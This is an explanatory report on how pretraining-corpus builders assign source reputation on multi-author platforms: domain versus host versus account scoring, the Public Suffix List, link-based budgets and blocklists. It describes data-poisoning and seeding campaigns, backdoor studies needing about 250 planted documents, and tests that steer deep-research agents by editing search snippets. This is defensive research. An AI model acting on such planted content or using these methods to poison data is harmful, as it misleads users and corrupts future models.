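# Choosing the unit of trust for platforms with many authors: site, section, account or document reputation in pretraining data

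## Why one domain is not one source

A language model acquires most of its knowledge during pretraining, when its developer trains it on a very large body of text called a pretraining corpus. Most of that text comes from the public web, and there is too much for anyone to read, so the people who build these corpora use software to filter and weight it. One signal they can use is source reputation, a score for how much to trust a text based on where it appeared or who published it, regardless of what it says.

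Builders who score sources often score whole domains. This works reasonably well for a newspaper or a government agency, but poorly for Reddit, Medium, GitHub, Substack and the blog hosts, where a great many unrelated authors publish under one domain name. The nonprofit Common Crawl, whose web archive feeds many training corpora, captured 19.4 million pages under blogspot.com in its December 2025 crawl. Wikipedia.org was second, with less than a quarter as many. The blogspot.com pages were spread across 243,824 host names, most of them presumably separate blogs, and a single score for the domain would cover them all.

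A corpus builder therefore has to choose a unit of trust, the level at which each score is assigned: a site, a section of a site, an account, a document or a passage. The choice affects honest writers, whose text may be excluded from the corpus because of other text in the same unit. It also affects people who run seeding campaigns, which are coordinated efforts to publish text meant to shape what future models output or represent as true.

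### How a web page becomes training text

The process starts with a crawl, in which software follows links from page to page and saves what it finds. Reputation already affects this step. Common Crawl gives domains link-based scores, including harmonic centrality, which is higher when fewer link hops separate a domain from the rest of the web. Its crawler visits high-scoring sites more often, as Burns explains in *How SEOs Are Using Common Crawl's Web Graph Data for AI Ranking Signals* (2026). Burns infers that these sites are better represented in training data. However, later steps remove most repeat copies of a page, so the lasting advantage is probably that more of a high-scoring domain's pages are included.

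The steps that follow are similar across corpora, though their order varies. The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025), on an open language model, gives counts for each stage. The model's builders began with 104 Common Crawl snapshots holding 252.6 billion documents. They extracted the text, then removed pages from a blocklist of spam and adult sites, pages that were too short, too long, too repetitive or too full of symbols, and pages that a language classifier did not label as English. That left 38.8 billion documents. Deduplication, the removal of exact and near copies, cut the total to 9.7 billion. The builders then sorted the remaining documents into 24 topics and 20 levels of quality, and decided how often to use each group in training.

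Text extraction strips out a page's markup, menus and advertisements, and on a platform the markup often holds the only record of who wrote what. If the extraction software discards usernames and the boundaries between comments, nobody can score accounts or passages later without going back to the raw page.

The blocklist is the crudest form of source reputation, giving every listed address a score of zero. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a corpus from the Chinese company Meituan, started with 184.9 billion documents, of which 41.4 billion were unique. Its blocklist removed only 2.3 billion of those.

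Language filters remove many documents for reasons unrelated to trust. In the pipeline that *FineWeb2* (2025) took over from an earlier corpus, about 40% of Common Crawl's documents passed as English. Quality classifiers are small models that normally score a document's text without considering who wrote it. A builder could add reputation to their inputs, or apply a stricter threshold to text from doubtful sources. When Li and colleagues filtered by quality, they removed documents in the "online communities" category at a substantially higher rate than average, mainly for faults of form such as broken sentences and noise. A reputation penalty would add to the losses platforms already have at this stage.

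Deduplication can change which source a document is attributed to. *Olmo 3* kept the most recently crawled copy from each cluster of near-identical pages. If a news article also appears on a free blog, the surviving copy may carry either address, and any later score by source will depend on which one it carries. A builder who cares about reputation could instead keep the copy from the most trusted source.

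Weighting is the last step, and the one where an error in a trust score can do the most damage. One example curve in *Olmo 3* discards the lowest 40% of a topic's documents by quality and repeats the top 5% seven times. The same corpus draws code from a separate pool of GitHub files, selected for educational value, and increases it from 137 billion tokens (the word fragments that models process) to 409 billion, a decision about the platform as a whole. If a builder based such weights partly on reputation, a planted document with a good score would enter the training data several times.

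### Taking an address apart

A web page's address is the easiest evidence to get of where its text came from. The host is the full machine name, the part of the address before the first single slash. It contains the registered domain, the part that someone pays a registrar for, which technical papers also call the pay-level domain. *Analysis of the Web Graph Aggregated by Host and Pay-Level Domain* (2018) gives the example of www.foo.a.b.co.uk, where the whole string is the host and b.co.uk is the registered domain. The paper's data, from a 2017 crawl, contained 1.3 billion hosts but only 91 million registered domains.

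A section is a part of the platform with its own address, such as a subdomain, a path or a subreddit (one of Reddit's topic forums). An account is an identity someone posts under on the platform, and one person can hold many. A document is a page or file that the corpus stores as one item. A passage is a stretch of text inside a document with its own author, such as one comment in a thread.

The invented addresses below show where each unit sits.

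| Address | Registered domain | Host | Section | Account | Document and its passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `www.reddit.com/r/homebakers/comments/1k2m9x/flat_loaf/` | reddit.com | www.reddit.com | r/homebakers | Not in the address; each post and comment on the page has a username | A thread; every comment is a passage |
| `medium.com/@annabakes/flat-loaves-3f9c1d` | medium.com | medium.com | The path @annabakes | annabakes | An article; readers' responses are passages |
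| `github.com/annabakes/loaf-timer/blob/main/README.md` | github.com | github.com | The repository loaf-timer | annabakes owns the repository; others may have written parts of it | A file; contributions by different people are passages |
| `annabakes.substack.com/p/flat-loaves` | substack.com | annabakes.substack.com | The same subdomain | The address names a publication, which may have several writers | A post; readers' comments are passages |
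| `annabakes.blogspot.com/2025/03/flat-loaves.html` | blogspot.com | annabakes.blogspot.com | The same subdomain | The blog's owner, whose profile name may differ | A post; readers' comments are passages |

Scoring by host separates publications on Substack and Blogspot, but does almost nothing to separate authors or forums on Reddit, Medium and GitHub, because those platforms put them in the URL path. Reddit is the hardest of the five because its URLs give the forum and thread but not the author, and a single thread may have hundreds of authors.

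### The public suffix list

Software cannot find the registered domain by counting dots, because each registry sets its own policy on where names can be registered. The domain example.com is registered directly under com, while example.co.uk is registered under co.uk. Browser makers needed to identify the registered domain so that one website could not set a cookie for every other site under co.uk. No algorithm could identify it, so Mozilla began compiling a list by hand in the mid-2000s.

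Volunteers now maintain the Public Suffix List, which contains the endings under which people can register names directly, such as com, co.uk and pvt.k12.ma.us. Software finds the longest listed ending that matches a host, adds the next label to the left, and treats the result as one site.

The Public Suffix List has two divisions. One holds the suffixes that registries run under the authority of ICANN, the body that coordinates the domain name system. The other, labelled "private", holds domains that companies submit because their customers control the subdomains. *History of the Public Suffix List* (2021) notes that the same people probably run forums.example.com and mail.example.com, while two addresses under github.io probably have different owners, since GitHub lets anyone open a page there. The first private entry, for a service of the browser company Opera, dates from November 2009.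 Google's blogspot.com was among the next, although the maintainers rolled that entry back for two years. They separated the two divisions after a discussion in 2011.

The choice between divisions changes a corpus builder's unit of trust. Given annabakes.github.io, software that uses only the ICANN division returns github.io, a source with many thousands of authors, while software that uses both divisions returns annabakes.github.io, which has one owner. Mozilla notes that most applications use both without distinction, and its documentation calls the result the "registered domain" in either case, even where nobody paid a registrar for it. Common Crawl's ranking of domains, by contrast, lists github.io as a single entry with 26,018 hosts. Two teams can both report that they score registered domains and mean different things, so a builder should check which divisions the software uses.

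The private division helps, but it is an unreliable guide to which domains are platforms. The maintainers of the Public Suffix List accept private entries only from the domain's owner, generally decline small projects, and warn that an entry is no sign of security or trust. A platform with millions of authors may be missing because its owner never asked. Copies of the list also go out of date. *A First Look At The Privacy Harms Of The Public Suffix List*, by McQuistin, Snyder and colleagues, examines open-source projects that carried outdated versions. The list also covers only host names. In the December 2025 crawl, github.com had about 249,000 pages on 42 hosts, and no entry in the list could separate those pages by author.

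### Why domain reputation worked at all

The argument for scoring domains is that they cost money, while host names inside a domain are free. Lee, Leonard and colleagues (2009) made this argument in *IRLbot*, a paper on the web crawler they built at Texas A&M University. Their crawler kept running into spammers who generated endless new host names inside a single domain, so any score that counted hosts would have rewarded whoever created the most. Lee and colleagues wanted evidence that "spammers must pay for", so they gave each registered domain a budget of pages according to how many other registered domains linked to it. They also considered servers' IP addresses, which cost money too, but these had proven less effective because link farms with large blocks of addresses gained too much and unrelated sites on a shared server gained too little.

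Domains are cheap enough for a well-funded campaign to buy hundreds, but the fee still matters because the total rises with the number of identities and each new domain starts with no links or standing. Ownership matters more, because a registered domain usually has one owner who decides what appears there and suffers if its score falls. If good standing is worth V to the owner, planting text would bring a gain of G, and a builder detects the planting and cuts the score with probability p, then planting is worthwhile only if G is greater than p times V. An established newspaper has a large V, so it would need a larger gain to justify planting text at the same probability of detection.

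This reasoning fails on a platform. The person who plants the text does not own the domain, so V is the value of one account, which is close to zero for a burner account that its holder uses a few times and abandons. The platform's owner has a lot to lose, but did not write the text and in most cases did not read it before it went up. A few hundred bad pages also won't noticeably lower the score of a domain with millions. The author benefits from the owner's reputation and can do so again under another name. When one party controls many identities at once, researchers call this tactic a Sybil attack.

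Lee and colleagues had already faced this problem. They could not cap the number of hosts per domain, because blogspot then claimed more than 50 million users, each with a unique host name. Instead, they allowed a well-linked domain any number of hosts, with one budget for everything under it. This suited their goal of stopping spam from using up the crawler's bandwidth. They left other software to sort out small spam sites later. A corpus builder who borrows the method to judge whether text is trustworthy is using it for a task that its designers set aside.

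The number of hosts under a domain doesn't show whether it is a platform. The University of Oxford's domain had 1,245 hosts in the December 2025 crawl, about thirty times as many as github.com. Yet the university largely decides who may publish under its name, while GitHub accepts nearly anyone who signs up. A domain score is meaningful when the owner selects the authors, and a builder cannot tell from an address whether the owner does.

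### The two errors

When unrelated authors share one score, a builder can trust planted text or lose honest text because of what the other authors wrote. A rule's honest loss is the share of legitimate text that it removes or weights down.

Suppose a platform holds 10,000 documents, ten from each of 1,000 accounts, and 20 of the accounts belong to a seeding campaign. The platform then has 200 planted documents and 9,800 genuine ones. A builder who trusts the whole site admits all 200 planted documents, while one who blocks it loses all 9,800 genuine ones. Halving the site's weight loses half the value of the genuine text, and planted text still makes up 2% of what the model trains on from that platform.

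A builder can do better with smaller units. Suppose a unit contains P planted and H honest documents, and the builder assigns a harm of a to each planted document admitted and b to each honest one lost. Admitting the whole unit causes a harm of aP and rejecting it causes bH, so the best decision causes the smaller of the two. If the builder splits the unit and makes the best decision for each part, the total harm cannot rise, because the builder can still apply the old decision to every part. It falls whenever different parts call for different decisions. In the example, a builder who knew which 20 accounts were planted could remove them without losing any honest documents.

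Judging accounts separately requires knowing something about each one. A site with 10,000 documents offers plenty of evidence, but an account with ten offers little. The crawl may hold even less, since Common Crawl's December 2025 archive had an average of between six and seven pages for each Substack host. A campaign to plant 200 documents could also post each one from a new account, so that no account has a record to judge. The builder must then either trust new accounts by default, which admits the whole campaign, or distrust them, which also excludes every honest new writer.

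## What a seeding campaign on these platforms looks like

Researchers and journalists have documented several campaigns that planted text on Reddit, Medium, GitHub and blog hosts. Most of the people behind them wanted to reach human readers or chatbots that search the web, and only a few set out to influence training. The campaigns still matter to a corpus builder because a crawler collects a post regardless of its author's purpose. They are also the best available evidence of how many accounts seeders use and how they spread their text.

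### Campaigns on record

Secondary Infektion was an influence operation that an unidentified group ran from Russia. Facebook found the first cluster of the operation's accounts in May 2019. In *Operation Secondary Infektion* (2019), DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, then traced fake accounts on Medium, Reddit and dozens of other sites. *Exposing Secondary Infektion* (Nimmo, Francois and colleagues, 2020) identified at least 2,500 items in seven languages, posted on more than 300 platforms between January 2014 and early 2020.

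The operators typically created an account, posted one article and abandoned the account within an hour. They were active on Reddit, Medium and Quora, but they used blogging forums more than the main social networks. Each new account started with no followers, and almost none of the posts drew measurable engagement, but the method helped the operators hide. Finding one account rarely led investigators to the next because most had posted only once, and a typical platform held only about eight of the 2,500 items. The operators kept to their methods even after they were exposed, and Recorded Future (2021) called the operation "consistent but stagnated".

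A page that nobody reads can still enter a crawl, although a page with few links pointing to it is less likely to. Secondary Infektion's failure to attract an audience would therefore not matter for seeding. Moderation would limit seeding, because a post that a platform deletes before the crawler arrives never becomes training text. Nimmo and colleagues thought it highly likely that platforms had already removed a significant part of the operation's output, often under ordinary spam rules.

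Sellers have a more direct reason to plant text. *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026) reports on r/biohackers, a subreddit about supplements and experimental drugs. Its moderators said that companies selling hormone replacement therapy and peptides (short chains of amino acids, some sold as grey-market drugs) were covertly posting there so that chatbots would pick up their claims. In late May 2026 the moderators banned new posts on both subjects, which also blocked honest posts from members who wanted to describe their own treatment.

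Other groups plant false text openly. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group about data poisoning that gained 46,000 followers in about seven months. In one coordinated effort, people posted an absurd story that President Trump had died of rabies, and DuckDuckGo's AI search summary repeated it for a time. Reddit says it removes coordinated fake posts elsewhere, but it left this group alone because it considers the content satire. That may be sensible for human readers, who can see the joke, but a corpus builder can't rely on Reddit's decision when choosing training data.

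Website owners can also take part. The Register's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them* covers Poison Fountain, a campaign in which people in the AI industry ask website operators to add links that deliver corrupted data to AI crawlers. The case for scoring domains depends on owners wanting to protect their standing with corpus builders, and an owner who joins this campaign cares little about that standing.

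### Seeding with good intentions

Some people seed text to make future models behave better. Silverbook, in *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice*, worried that stories about treacherous AI teach models to think of themselves as treacherous. Silverbook guessed that training sets held about 700 million words of fiction about misbehaving AI and 300 million about well-behaved AI, and that doubling the latter would cost around $7,000. The project later produced 5,000 novels about a helpful AI, and roughly a billion tokens of text in all. *Special Persona Training*, a later progress report, doubted the usefulness of one version of the idea, in which models learn to see themselves as benevolent angels.

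Experiments support the general approach. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and added synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well, which made up about 1% of the training tokens. They then gave the models scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, meaning contrary to what the system's developers would want. The share of misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9%. On a separate set of questions for which they had written no matching documents, it fell from 40% to 6%.

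A writing contest about AI and animal welfare has a similar aim. *Write the Future Sentient Beings Deserve* asks entrants not to mention training data or the project, so that each piece stands on its own as publishable writing. The contest's announcement, *make the future non human beings deserve*, more openly describes a plan to compile the best pieces and offer them directly to AI labs.

A trust rule cannot detect motive. It can use an address, an account's history, the timing of posts and the similarity of their wording, but a peptide seller and an animal-welfare campaigner could look the same on all four. Robbie Ford of Monash University told AdNews that poisoning groups do much the same thing as brands that optimise their text for chatbots. A builder who wants the well-meant text can accept it when someone offers it openly, because the builder then knows the source and can read the material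 first. If the same text arrives through a crawl, from accounts that don't disclose their connection, the builder has no basis for treating it differently from any other campaign.

### Search time and training time

Planted text can change a chatbot's answers through search or through training. In search, the system looks up web pages while it is answering and copies passages from them into the model's prompt, without changing the model itself. New text can take effect within hours, and the effect ends when the page drops out of the search results. In training, the text has to enter a crawl, survive the filters and change the model's parameters. That usually takes months, but the effect can last after the page is gone.

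News coverage often confuses content a model learned in pretraining with content it found by searching. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who published a made-up ranking of technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. Less than 24 hours later, Google's Gemini was repeating it. The title refers to training data, but a day is too short for pretraining, so Gemini almost certainly found the page by searching. The rabies story probably spread the same way, since it appeared in a search engine's summary.

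A fraud from November 2024 is harder to classify. A trader asked ChatGPT for a script to buy tokens on Solana, a blockchain, through a trading site that had no official programming interface. ChatGPT's code sent the private key to the trader's wallet to a fraudulent interface, and thieves took about $2,500 within 30 minutes. *Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2025) reports that the scammers had spread documentation for this interface across GitHub, Postman, Stack Exchange and Medium. GitHub quickly removed the repository that the victim reported, according to heise's *ChatGPT*, but the operation was still running in August 2025 under a slightly different domain name.

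Chen and colleagues present the case as an example of contaminated training data. However, an editor's note in CryptoSlate's *Blockchain security firm warns of AI code poisoning risk* points out that the victim's screenshot lists sources, which suggests that ChatGPT had searched the web. The scammers had also registered the domain only two months earlier, so the text had little time to pass through a crawl and a training run. The case is still good evidence of how people spread planted text over several platforms, but it does little to show that the text reached a model through training.

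The main experiment in *Scam2Prompt* is stronger evidence about training, because it excluded search. Chen and colleagues took pages from databases of known scams, had language models write ordinary programming requests related to them, and gave the requests to four models. On average, 4.24% of the resulting code contained a malicious address. They then took 1,377 requests that had produced malicious code from all four models and gave them to seven newer models, which did the same for 12.9% to 47.3% of the requests. Those rates are high partly because the requests had already worked on other models. The models probably learned most of these addresses in training, though a few could be plausible guesses that scammers had also registered. The experiment doesn't show whether the scammers were trying to influence models or only people.

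Posts written to influence search can also end up in training data. If a seller's post stays on Reddit long enough for a chatbot to find it, it may also stay long enough for a crawler to archive it, and then the builder of the next corpus has to deal with it.

### One altered page among an agent's sources

The most detailed measurements of search-time influence concern deep-research agents, which split a question into many web searches, read the results and write a report with citations. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) tested three open systems on 176 questions in 11 topics, including cancelling a cable contract, choosing antivirus software and finding a good brunch. They favoured subjects where people rely on community advice and where manipulation could be profitable, so the results don't describe web searches in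 general.

Zhang and colleagues first counted how often the agents retrieved pages from eight platforms, including Reddit, YouTube, Wikipedia and Medium. Reddit accounted for more than half of these pages in every system. The agents also repeatedly retrieved the same pages for different questions, and one retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a product-comparison topic.

They then simulated an attack without posting anything online. For each topic, they picked the platform page that an agent retrieved most often. Whenever the search engine returned that page, their software added about 13 words to the page's snippet to recommend a made-up product, restaurant or service.

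| System | Platforms' share of retrieved pages | Runs that returned the altered page | Reports naming the invented entity, if the page came up | Reports naming it, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 16.7% | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 18.7% | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 23.4% | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

Plausibility made a large difference. When STORM retrieved the altered page, it always mentioned an invented roadside-assistance service but never an invented cryptocurrency. The attack also worked when the agents read whole Reddit threads instead of snippets. With about 130 words added to the end of each of three threads, between 18% and 31% of all reports named the invented entity. After people on supplement forums reported real attacks of this kind, Zhang and colleagues also tested 460 questions adapted from such forums. In that test, 10% of the reports mentioned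 a compound that doesn't exist.

Zhang and colleagues could not test the attack on commercial systems without planting text on the live web, but they did count the sources those systems cited. The eight platforms supplied 12.1% of the sources that Google's Gemini Deep Research cited, and only three of the 748 that OpenAI's system cited. Blocking the platforms in Co-STORM lowered the average quality score of its reports only slightly, from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, but they caution that the score mostly reflects how well the model writes and is not very sensitive to which sources it used.

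These results don't measure the effect of planted text in pretraining. The models' parameters never changed, and the altered text competed with at most a few dozen other pages, whereas a pretraining document is one of billions. The 37% mention rate therefore can't be used to predict how one Reddit comment would affect a model trained on it. The results do show why sellers would target platforms, because many answers draw on a few predictable pages that anyone can add to. Snippets with planted text also scored as slightly more fluent than ordinary user posts on three automatic measures, so a filter that removes awkward writing from a pretraining corpus would tend to keep them.

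### How much planted text training takes

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how many planted documents it takes to give a model a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger phrase. The researchers trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on amounts of text suited to each size. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 planted documents that paired a trigger phrase with gibberish. They also varied the amount of clean text and repeated every setting three times, for a total of 72 models.

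With 250 planted documents, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise, but with 100 the attack failed. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and this did not protect them. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training text. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the planted documents' smaller share of the training text.

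They also acknowledge that they tested a narrow set of behaviours and did not test whether the backdoors survive post-training, the later stages in which developers turn a raw model into an assistant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has since shown that trigger-activated behaviour can survive those stages. With 2,500 planted documents, however, it appeared on only 1.4% of test prompts, in a single run.

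The figure of 250 is for trigger phrases and does not apply to general beliefs. A trigger phrase almost never appears in ordinary text, so the model learns what follows it almost entirely from the planted text, but a false claim about a well-known drug has to compete with everything else in the corpus about that drug. Planting a belief therefore probably takes more text than planting a trigger, and more for well-covered subjects than for obscure ones.

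Experiments on false beliefs mostly use fine-tuning, in which researchers train an existing model further on a small set of documents. *Believe It or Not (2025)* reports that implanting a false fact this way typically takes 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and that outlandish claims benefit from more. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt? (2026)* reports that an 8-billion-parameter model's belief rate across 40 false facts was 8% with one document per fact, 28% with 100 and 32% with 500. Neither result can be applied to pretraining, where the same documents would be spread among billions of others. *Rewriting History (2025)* is more relevant because it covers changes to pretraining data. Adding documents relevant to a fact made models more likely to learn it, but did not guarantee it.

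Changing a model's general disposition may take far more text than planting a backdoor. Tice and colleagues added about 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic documents, roughly 13,000 times as much as the planted text in the 13-billion-parameter backdoor experiment. They were not looking for the smallest amount that works, so less than their 1% may be enough.

If an attack needs a fixed number of documents, a tiny percentage of planted text doesn't mean the corpus is safe, because the percentage falls as the corpus grows while the attack works as well as before. In a corpus the size of Olmo 3's deduplicated pool, 250 planted documents would make up one in every 39 million, and a random sample of 10,000 documents would have about a one in 4,000 chance of including any of them.

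The number of planted documents that get through is a more useful measure. If a trust rule removes a share r of a campaign's documents, the campaign has to publish 250 / (1 − r) of them for 250 to survive. A rule that removes 90% raises the requirement to 2,500, the number of items investigators attributed to Secondary Infektion over six years. A rule that removes 99% raises it to 25,000. Imperfect rules are therefore worth having, provided that the campaign can't easily publish more, which depends on the accounts it uses.

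### Four campaign shapes

The documented cases suggest four ways to arrange a campaign. The table applies each of them to 250 planted items.

| Shape | Accounts | Planted items per account | What the builder can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prolific new account | 1 | 250 | Many posts and a short history |
| Many burners | 250 | 1 | One post each and no history |
| A few aged accounts | 5 | 50 | Planted posts on top of an older, ordinary-looking record |
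| Comments on other people's pages | Any number | Varies | Pages whose addresses and main authors are genuine |

Running a campaign from a single prolific account takes the least work. In the Solana fraud, a security firm told CryptoSlate that one GitHub user had created multiple repositories to promote the fake interface. An account like this leaves plenty of evidence, and a builder who identifies it can remove everything at once, but someone has to look for it first. Zhang and colleagues describe an editor on Chinese Wikipedia who wrote hundreds of fake articles about Russian history, which went undiscovered for more than a decade.

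A campaign with many burner accounts would resemble Secondary Infektion, whose operators spent less than an hour on each account. At that rate, one person working full time could post 250 items by hand in about six weeks, and software could do it much faster. This is a simple Sybil attack in which each account posts one document, so removing an account removes only that document.

Aged accounts are for sale. DomainTools' *Account Trafficking Websites in December 2024* (2025) counted more than 100 newly registered domains in one month whose sites claimed to sell aged or verified accounts. Thieves obtain many of these accounts through hacking or phishing. One seller in DomainTools' *Account Farmers and Sellers* advertised verified accounts on 11 platforms, including Reddit, for $2.10 to $40 each. At those prices five accounts would cost at most $200, though accounts with a long, convincing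 history may cost more. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for burners, because it shows a market for accounts but not a campaign that used bought accounts to influence a model.

Someone who plants comments on other people's pages doesn't need a page or a reputation of their own. The comment appears next to a genuine author's text, at an address the builder may already trust, and a score for the whole page covers both the comment and the author's text. The deep-research experiment simulated this at search time. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) found that planted comments can reach pretraining data too.

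## Scoring the whole site

The simplest defence against these campaigns is to make one decision for each registered domain. A builder can give the domain a score, limit how many of its pages enter the corpus, or ban it. The builder doesn't need to know who wrote each page, but the decision applies equally to a careful blogger and a burner account.

### A page budget based on links

Lee and colleagues took this approach with IRLbot, which downloaded 6.4 billion pages between June and August 2007. Their method of budgeting pages by links is called STAR (Spam Tracking and Avoidance through Reputation).

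STAR first reduces every link to a pair of registered domains. If annabakes.blogspot.com links to a recipe on example.com, the crawler records that blogspot.com links to example.com. It records each pair once, however many pages contain the link. A domain's in-degree is the number of different domains that link to it, so ten thousand free blogs on blogspot.com add only one to the in-degree of a site they all link to.

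The crawler then converts the in-degree into a budget, the number of pages it will accept from the domain in each round. Lee and colleagues gave most domains a budget of 10 pages. The 10,000 domains with the highest in-degrees received more, on a linear scale from 10 to 10,000. If the scale followed rank, the domain ranked r had a budget of 10,000 − 9,990(r − 1)/9,999, which gives the fifth-ranked domain 9,996 pages.

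All the hosts under a domain share its budget, and the crawler defers any addresses over that budget to later rounds. If it finds 25,000 new addresses on a domain with a budget of 10,000, it queues the first 10,000 for the next round, another 10,000 for the second, and the remaining 5,000 for the third. With a budget of 10, the same addresses would take 2,500 rounds. The crawler keeps the surplus because a domain with few links may still be worth reading and may gain more links as the crawl continues.

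Blogspot.com ranked fifth, behind Microsoft, Google, Yahoo and Adobe, with links from 1,195,991 domains. The IRLbot crawler downloaded 347,613 pages from it, more than from any other domain, while 99% of domains supplied fewer than 3,044 each. Even so, the crawler must have seen fewer than 1% of the blogs that Blogspot claimed to host.

The links that determined this budget pointed to particular blogs, but all blogs on the platform shared it. Once the crawler had found a link to a new spam blog, that blog's pages could use the budget and delay the crawling of pages from the blogs that had attracted the links. Lee and colleagues checked the top 1,000 domains by hand and found that most were legitimate. This supports using link counts to measure a domain's standing, but it doesn't test the pages inside a platform.

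They knew about this limitation. They noted that the same link counts could classify each host or subdirectory, but implemented this only for domains. They also wrote that ranking domains was "not sufficient for preventing all types of spam" and left finer methods for future work.

### Every blog in one node

Common Crawl still groups sites this way in the data it publishes. It releases two graphs of the web's links, one with a node for each host and one with a node for each registered domain. The domain graph uses only the ICANN division of the Public Suffix List (Nagel, 2017, *Host- and Domain-Level Web Graphs Aug/Sept/Oct 2017*), so it merges foo.blogspot.com and every other blog on the platform into one node, blogspot.com, while the host graph keeps them separate. In Common Crawl's *Host- and Domain-Level Web Graphs May, June, and July 2026* (2026), the host graph has 240.4 million nodes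 and the domain graph has 118.0 million.

Grouping hosts by domain takes away most of what a spammer gains by inventing host names. The 2017 host graph had 5.1 billion nodes, and Nagel estimated that perhaps half or more were link spam. Common Crawl identified 300,000 spam domains that together held 2.25 billion hosts, an average of 7,500 each. Those domains accounted for 44% of the nodes in the host graph but would make up only about 0.3% of the 93 million nodes in the domain graph.

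On a blog platform, grouping has the opposite effect. Common Crawl ranks nodes by harmonic centrality, which its *cc webgraph statistics* defines as the sum, over all other nodes, of one divided by the distance in links. A new blog that nobody links to would score zero as a separate node. In the domain graph, it gets the score of blogspot.com, which reflects links to every blog on the platform. A campaign can therefore get a high score for a burner blog that has no links to it.

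The page counts show how many hosts a single domain score can cover. These figures are from Common Crawl's December 2025 crawl:

| Registered domain | Pages captured | Hosts | Pages per host |
|---|---|---|---|
| blogspot.com | 19,366,654 | 243,824 | 79.4 |
| weebly.com | 304,279 | 72,113 | 4.2 |
| github.io | 292,857 | 26,018 | 11.3 |
| wixsite.com | 282,467 | 84,530 | 3.3 |
| substack.com | 266,305 | 41,284 | 6.5 |

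Five domain scores would cover 467,769 hosts. Blogspot.com alone supplied about one in 112 pages in the crawl, so a wrong score for it would affect a noticeable part of a corpus.

The pattern has probably not changed much in newer crawls. The latest, from October 2026, is about the same size, at 2.16 billion pages according to Common Crawl. A summary of the April 2026 crawl posted on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, uses the same grouping and gives it as the reason blog hosts top the list of domains.

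### Blocklists in open corpora

Builders of open corpora commonly ban web addresses before they examine any text. Several follow the method of *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023), which started with a list of about 4.6 million banned addresses. The list was originally made to restrict web access at universities. About 4.5 million entries were for adult sites, and 42,445 were for phishing and malware.

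The builders tried the list on 832 million pages, and it matched 6.04 million (0.73%). They then inspected by hand every entry that had matched more than 4,000 times and found that some were harmless, including pop culture news sites and blogging platforms. The list wrongly blocked fewer than 100 domains, but those domains accounted for a significant portion of the pages it removed. The builders took them off the list.

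Any builder can copy this check with little effort, and it works because wrongly banned platforms tend to produce many matches. It is less useful for small platforms. A community blog host with 3,000 pages in the sample would have stayed banned without anyone looking at it.

Later corpora have kept the approach. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) lists URL filtering first among the steps used to build FineWeb, a large English corpus from Hugging Face, and *FineWeb2* specifies that the blocklist was for adult content. *FLUX* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2026) describes the filtering in DCLM, another widely used open corpus, as RefinedWeb-style. The FLUX pipeline itself removes every document from domains associated with adult content. The *Olmo 3* pipeline also blocked spam and adult sites.

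These bans mostly concern subject matter and safety, and only slightly reflect whether a site's claims are reliable. *From Data to Device* (2026), on a small German-first language model, comes closer to scoring trust. The model's builders used the public blocklist UT1 to exclude addresses in categories that included advertising, malware, phishing and fake news.

UT1 has a different purpose from a trust score. According to *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022), schools usually use it to control internet access, and its maintainer updates it two or three times a week with contributions from people and software. It has a separate list for each theme, including one for blogs, so a dataset builder who selected every theme would ban ordinary blogs along with pornography. Each list contains both whole domains and individual URLs, so it can block the adult pages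 on a social network without blocking the whole network.

The software has to preserve that distinction. Suppose the list contains badblog.blogspot.com. If a builder shortens each crawled page's address to its registered domain before looking it up, the software searches for blogspot.com, finds no match and lets the bad blog through. If the builder also shortens the entries on the list, the software blocks every blog on blogspot.com. It is safer to keep the entries as they are and compare each page with the list at every level, from the full URL up to the domain.

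A blocklist offers little protection against a seeding campaign on a platform. An address appears on the list only after someone notices and reports it, and people may never report a burner account with one unremarkable post. Applying this month's list to a crawl from two years ago helps somewhat, because the list includes addresses people have reported since the crawl.

Some builders also choose sites to include. For one part of its training data, *Olmo 3* used its own crawl, which started from hand-made lists of scientific, educational and general websites considered valuable. It then kept only the top 2.83% of what it had crawled, ranked by a quality classifier, so coming from a chosen source wasn't enough for a page to be included. A builder who puts a platform on such a list should be at least as careful, since the people who approved the platform can't have approved all its authors.

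Comparing the data before and after filtering can help show what a blocklist did to a platform. *Practical Datasets for Analyzing LLM Corpora Derived from Common Crawl* (Hagar and Bandy, 2025) provides page statistics by domain for 96 Common Crawl snapshots and the URLs in three finished corpora, including RefinedWeb. If a blog host has many pages in the crawls but almost none in a corpus, some filter has removed them. The comparison doesn't show which filter, so the builder would still have to check the blocklist.

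### One credibility label per domain

A builder who wants to judge reliability directly can use credibility labels. DomainRel, a dataset on Hugging Face, labels 674,737 domains as reliable or unreliable. Its curators combined lists of phishing, malware and misinformation sites with Wikipedia editors' ratings of sources. One of the phishing collections had labels for individual URLs, so the curators reduced the URLs to domains, averaged the labels for each domain and rounded the average at 0.5.

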